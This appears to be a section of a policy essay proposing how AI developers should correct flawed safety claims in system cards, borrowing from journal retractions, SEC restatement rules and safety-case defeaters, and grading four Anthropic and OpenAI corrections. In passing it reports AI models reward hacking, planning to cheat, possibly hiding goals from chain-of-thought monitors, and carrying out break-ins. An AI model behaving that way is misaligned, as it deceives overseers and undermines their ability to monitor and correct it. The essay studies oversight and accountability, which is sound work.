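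A journal can publish an expression of concern to warn readers before it reaches a decision. COPE recommends one when the concerns are credible but the editor does not yet know enough to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when the investigation will take several months. The notice can appear early because it does not commit the journal to a conclusion. When one fraud affects many papers, COPE advises that each retraction notice state that the paper belongs to a larger group with the same problem.

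Some journals change articles without publishing a notice. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) lists 131 such articles, and an update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), adds 32 more. These cases were found by chance, mostly by people who noticed that two copies of a paper differed, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

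Eight of the 32 new cases involved changes to an article's content. The publisher Elsevier, for example, replaced images in three papers without a notice, although it had said it does not correct articles that way. It retracted all three, but only 4 to 12 months after readers spotted the new images.

In another 16 cases, which looked like routine administration, the publisher MDPI had moved articles out of special issues whose editors had co-written them. A directory of reputable open-access journals can remove a journal if such articles make up 25% or more of a special issue. If an editor had co-written 6 of 20 articles (30%), moving two of them elsewhere would leave 4 of 18 (22%). Aquarius and colleagues conclude that MDPI was lowering its percentages after the fact. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction. Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases. They recommend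 that publishers log every change in public, preferably through their online submission systems, which would make stealth corrections impossible.

### Withdrawn accounts

A company listed in the United States must tell investors when they should no longer rely on its past financial statements. It does this under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report urgent news. In *Remarks Before the 2006 AICPA National Conference*, SEC accountant Dorsey (2006) explained how the commission's staff read the rule.

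The company must file the notice within four business days of deciding that the statements are unreliable, even if it has not yet worked out the correct figures. If it files the notice on the same day as the corrected accounts, the staff will probably ask why the notice took so long. The notice must say explicitly that readers should not rely on the statements, and which periods it covers. Dorsey also recommended that companies describe each error separately, explain why nobody caught it earlier, and estimate its size if they can. If some facts are still missing, the company should say which ones and when it expects to have them.

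The company must also put the notice where investors will look for it. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) allows companies to report many kinds of urgent news in a quarterly or annual report due within days, but not the news that their accounts are unreliable. Under a related interpretation, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, it is "not sufficient to report the event in a periodic report". A company therefore cannot disclose an old error only in its next scheduled document, which would be the accounting equivalent of a later caveat.

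The four-day period starts when the company makes its decision, so a company that keeps studying the problem can put off the deadline. Dorsey acknowledged that the decision can take longer if the board has to make it. Some companies have also corrected their accounts without filing the notice first, a practice that a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office questioned.

### Safety cases and defeaters

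A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Engineers who write safety cases often list "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument could fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that refute a conclusion from those that only undercut it.

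Recording defeaters in advance makes it easier to trace the effects of a discovery. A simplified argument about an AI model might run as follows:

- Conclusion: the model rarely plans to cheat.
- Evidence: monitors that read its chain of thought found few such plans.
- Assumption: training did not reward the model for keeping such plans out of its reasoning.
- Possible defeater: the code that calculates rewards can read the reasoning.

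An adequate correction norm would require developers to record which assumptions each safety conclusion depends on. If engineers later find that the reward code had access to the model's chain of thought, they can use the record to find every conclusion that assumed it did not. Without the record, somebody has to remember which parts of a 200-page system card relied on the chain of thought.

AI developers have begun to state in advance what would undermine their safety claims. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to list conditions under which their justification for a model would fail, and Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment". But such a document can become a formality. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people who prepared the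 aircraft's safety case had started from the assumption that it was safe and had missed serious dangers.

### Seven requirements

The following list is an inference from these three fields and the AI cases. It is not a published standard, and no developer has agreed to it.

1. The developer states in advance what kinds of discovery will make it review a published safety claim.
2. It publishes a first notice within five business days of confirming such a discovery, and a decision within 30 days.
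3. The notice appears on the original document, including its web page and every copy the developer hosts.
4. The notice lists every model and every published conclusion that the problem affects.
5. The developer either gives a fresh argument for each affected conclusion or withdraws it.
6. Old versions stay online, with a label that marks them as old and a link to the current one.
7. Outsiders review the response, and the review is more thorough when more depends on the claim.

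A correction norm should apply when the evidence for a safety claim is undercut, as well as when the claim is shown to be false. Otherwise a developer can decline to correct anything by saying that it still believes its model is safe. US securities law has a usable test of whether information is important enough to disclose. In its guidance on cyberattacks, the SEC quotes the Supreme Court's standard, which is whether there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". For a system card, the equivalent of the shareholder might be a customer, regulator or researcher deciding how far to trust the model.

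The clock for the first notice should start when the responsible team confirms the fault, before anyone has decided how much it matters, which avoids the weakness in the accounting rule. The notice can work like an expression of concern, stating what the team found, what it does not yet know and when it will report back. Five business days is close to the accounting deadline and equals the time the EU Code allows for sending an approved update to regulators. The 30-day limit matches California's deadline for publishing changes to a safety framework. It is demanding but realistic, given that Anthropic took 21 days to raise its alignment risk rating after identifying the break-ins by its models. A developer that needs longer could publish its reasons and a new date.

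Listing the affected models and conclusions adapts COPE's advice on group retractions. If one training error affects three models, each model's card should name the other two. Aquarius and colleagues recommend logging every change. Readers can check such a log only if they can see what the document used to say, so developers should also preserve old versions.

Correcting a misspelt name does not need outside review. When a faulty result supported a risk rating, an outside expert should at least read the draft explanation. When the decision to release a model depended on the result, the reviewers also need access to confidential data. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies adopt a policy of getting outside feedback on deployment risks, with some accountability for whether their evidence supports their claims. The proposal did not link the depth of review to the stakes in this way.

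### Four corrections compared

The table applies the requirements to four of the cases described earlier. Neither company had accepted these requirements at the time, so the marks show how far each response fell short of the proposed norm, not whether a company broke a rule. "Unknown" means the answer depends on an unpublished date or on a comparison of card versions that nobody has yet reported.

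| Requirement | Impossible-tasks correction (Anthropic, 2025) | GPT-4.5 edit (OpenAI, 2025) | Reasoning text (Anthropic, April 2026) | Reasoning text (OpenAI, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Deadline | Partly | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice on the original | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Models and conclusions listed | Partly | No | Partly | At least partly |
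| Fresh argument or withdrawal | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Old versions preserved | Partly | None found | Partly | Unknown |
| Outside review | Not needed | Not needed | Partly | Yes |

The top row is the same throughout because neither company appears to have published a rule for when it would correct a system card. Anthropic's policy sets dates for new risk reports, but that schedule does not commit the company to revising an old document when it finds a fault.

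Anthropic's impossible-tasks correction fully meets the requirement for a notice, with a dated entry in the original card's changelog and a footnote beside the figures. It partly meets the deadline, because Anthropic corrected the card within 30 days of publishing the right figures elsewhere but posted no earlier warning on the card. It also partly meets the requirement to preserve old versions, because older copies remain at their original addresses but carry no notice that a newer one exists. No release decision depended on the result, so outside review was unnecessary.

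Anthropic's correction was weak at tracing the error through the document. It named both models and gave their old and new rates, but did not identify the conclusions that relied on the old ones. Anthropic reversed its comparison of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in a later document but left the old comparison in the corrected card, so the correction is rated "partly" for a fresh argument.

Another figure in the card also looks out of date. At the start of the chapter on reward hacking, Anthropic states that Opus 4 showed an average 67% decrease in such behaviour compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 a 69% decrease. Averaging the six rates in the corrected table gives a smaller decrease for Opus 4:

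1 − (9 + 13 + 51 + 19 + 15 + 2) / (44 + 23 + 78 + 80 + 54 + 4) ≈ 61%

The same method gives 69% for Sonnet 4, as stated. For Opus 4, using the faulty 5% instead of the corrected 19% gives a decrease of 66%, close to the stated 67%. Anthropic may have calculated its averages differently, but most likely it corrected the table but not the summary. Listing the affected conclusions would have required someone to check the summary.

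OpenAI changed the GPT-4.5 card within hours but published no notice, so the speed of the edit did not help readers. OpenAI named no affected conclusion and neither defended nor openly withdrew its statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. An outside writer linked to a copy of the first version, but OpenAI's page had no visible link to one. This case has the worst marks but probably did the least harm, because the deleted sentence reported no test result. One dated line on the page would have improved most of these marks.

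Anthropic did not publish the date on which it found the error behind its reasoning-text disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it responded. The copies of the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards described earlier predate the disclosure, so it is also unknown whether Anthropic added notices to them. The company named all three affected models, but it gave the share of affected episodes only for Mythos Preview and did not list the conclusions in the older cards that might need review.

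Anthropic's new argument is also uneven across models. In the April risk update, Anthropic made a full case for Mythos Preview that took the error into account. For earlier models, it argued that they could not have reliably hidden bad goals across so much use, and that no warning signs had appeared after release. This is a reason for confidence in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not discuss whether the exposed reasoning weakened that argument.

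Anthropic gave the 7 April version a separate address from the 10 April revision, but the changelog does not link to the 7 April version. Anthropic promised that some external reviewers would see the redacted passages. It did not publish a review of the error's effects alongside the disclosure, though one would have been appropriate because the error affected three models.

OpenAI's reasoning-text disclosure does best on substance. OpenAI gave new evidence that the affected models were still monitorable, let Redwood Research criticise the draft, and then revised it. A stricter assessor might fault the review because Redwood did not learn how much training OpenAI had done, but this limit seems proportionate because Redwood thought the models' direct risk was low.

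OpenAI's list is rated "at least partly" because OpenAI identified the affected models and examined the main conclusion at stake, whether readers can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. It is unclear whether OpenAI traced the error to particular statements in older cards, when it discovered the error, or whether it has amended those cards. The disclosure may therefore be either a complete correction or a thorough explanation that readers of the old cards never see.

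Adding up the marks would be misleading because the requirements differ in importance. When a model might be dangerous, a new argument matters more than an archived copy. The two companies did well on different requirements. Anthropic's 2025 correction was easy to find but incomplete, while OpenAI's 2026 explanation was well supported but may be hard to find from the documents it affects.

### Legal exposure and secrecy

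A company's lawyers may object that a notice saying "do not rely on this result" would help anyone who wants to sue. Listed companies face the same risk but file such notices because the law requires it. AI developers are mostly not required to, but silence also carries legal risks, since a developer that repeats a discredited claim may lose the good-faith protection in California's ban on misleading statements.

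Legislators could reduce the legal risk of correcting a claim by providing that a prompt correction is not, by itself, evidence that the original claim was unreasonable. Without this protection, a cautious lawyer could still advise a company to say nothing, because it is unsettled whether leaving an old claim online counts as making it again. A voluntary norm would also expose the companies that follow it to lawsuits that competitors avoid by staying silent.

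Most of a correction notice requires no confidential information, though developers may also say that a full explanation would reveal commercial secrets or help attackers. The model's name, the faulty result and the direction of the error are seldom useful to a competitor. Where the explanation depends on confidential facts, outsiders can check what the company leaves out. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave METR the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

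Information that could help attackers needs a different safeguard. Under US rules on serious cyberattacks, a company can delay its public report if the Attorney General determines in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC says that asking for a delay does not extend the deadline. An AI regulator could rule on delays in the same way as the Attorney General, so that a developer could not grant itself an extension.

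This does not help much when the most important fact is the one kept secret, as with the total amount of training for OpenAI's model. A reviewer who had seen that number could have told the public whether it changed the conclusion, but readers would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. That is an improvement if the reviewer is independent, but readers still could not check the evidence themselves.

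### Too many notices, too little time

If developers announced every change, readers would soon stop paying attention. The accounting rules avoid this by separating corrections from warnings. A company must file an Item 4.02 notice only when an error makes its accounts unreliable, judged by both the error's size and its nature. If the accounts are right but the machine-readable copy contains a material mistake, the SEC requires the company to correct that copy, but not to warn investors against relying on the accounts.

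The number of such warnings is manageable. *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*, an analysis by a company that sells data from these filings, covers more than 8,000 of them between 2004 and 2023, roughly 400 a year across the US market. AI developers would need far fewer. Of the 19 changelog entries counted earlier in four Anthropic cards, only one changed a result that supported a conclusion about a model's behaviour. Under the proposed norm, all 19 would stay in the changelog and that one would also get a prominent notice.

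Separate notices would make important corrections easier to find. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reasonably led its account of Anthropic's 186-page August risk report with the unreleased model, but an Opus 4.6 user who wanted to know about that model's exposed reasoning would have had to find the relevant section of the report, which thezvi identifies as 5.2.3. A single page listing every notice by model would take that reader straight to it.

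Developers would still decide which errors deserve a notice, and the MDPI cases show that a change that looks administrative can serve the publisher's interests. A complete log would let outsiders challenge those decisions afterwards, though it would not guarantee that anyone does.

Safety claims about older models are still worth correcting, despite another practical objection, that developers replace their models every few months and a correction may arrive when hardly anyone uses the model. Developers continue to rely on old results in new documents. Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 partly on its assessment of an earlier model, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones. Some models also last longer than people expect. OpenAI still listed GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2026, almost three years after it began offering fine-tuning for the model. Accounting has a comparable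 principle: according to the SEC, a company must still assess whether a cyberattack was important enough to report even if the attack has ended.

A sensible norm would require correction notices only while the developer offers the model or relies on its results in a current document. Rerunning old tests is expensive and often not worthwhile for a retired model, so the developer could withdraw the result instead. This limit works for models that a company can switch off, but it does not settle how long Meta should keep correcting documents about Llama 2, whose weights people can use indefinitely.

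### Whether disclosure discourages looking

The most serious objection is that a developer can avoid embarrassing corrections by not looking for errors. Share prices fall on average after companies withdraw their financial statements, according to *Stock Price Reactions to Item 4.02 Disclosures in SEC Form 8-K Filings*. This does not prove that investors punish honesty, because the notice also reveals that the business may be in worse shape than they thought. Either way, a company deciding whether to look for errors faces the same loss.

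Invented numbers show when looking pays. Suppose that a published claim contains an error. Finding and disclosing it would cost the developer 10 units of reputation. If the developer does not look, there is a probability q that outsiders expose the error, which would cost 40 units. Not looking is cheaper on average when:

40 × q < 10, or q < 25%

Outsiders find jailbreaks quickly, so the chance q that they find an error in a claim about refusals may be well above 25%, in which case the developer does better to look for errors itself. Outsiders have almost no way to find errors in private reward code. If q is 1% there, a developer that doesn't look faces an average penalty of 0.4 units, while one that finds and discloses an error faces a penalty of 10. Even if the penalty for disclosure were halved, the developer would still do much better not to look.

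The calculation leaves out reasons to look for problems that have nothing to do with reputation. A training error can make a model worse, and many employees want to know whether their models are safe. OpenAI built its system for detecting exposed reasoning although no outsider had found the problem. Anthropic reported break-ins that two of the affected organisations had not noticed.

Critics can help by judging how a company handled an error separately from the error itself. Redwood Research did this in its article on Anthropic's exposed reasoning. It called the company's processes inadequate in the title, but also wrote that it was grateful for the disclosure and wanted to encourage more. Anthropic had admitted that its errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". An index could reward such candour by giving credit for errors a company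 found and reported itself, since counting errors alone would favour companies that publish little.

However, praise from specialists is unlikely to outweigh bad headlines, and it does nothing about a developer that never looks for errors. A correction norm therefore needs a separate duty to search for errors that outsiders cannot see. A developer could promise to inspect a random sample of its reward code's inputs before each release and to publish the sample size, even when it finds nothing. An independent auditor could then check that the search took place. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but it is unclear whether they will cover this kind of search.
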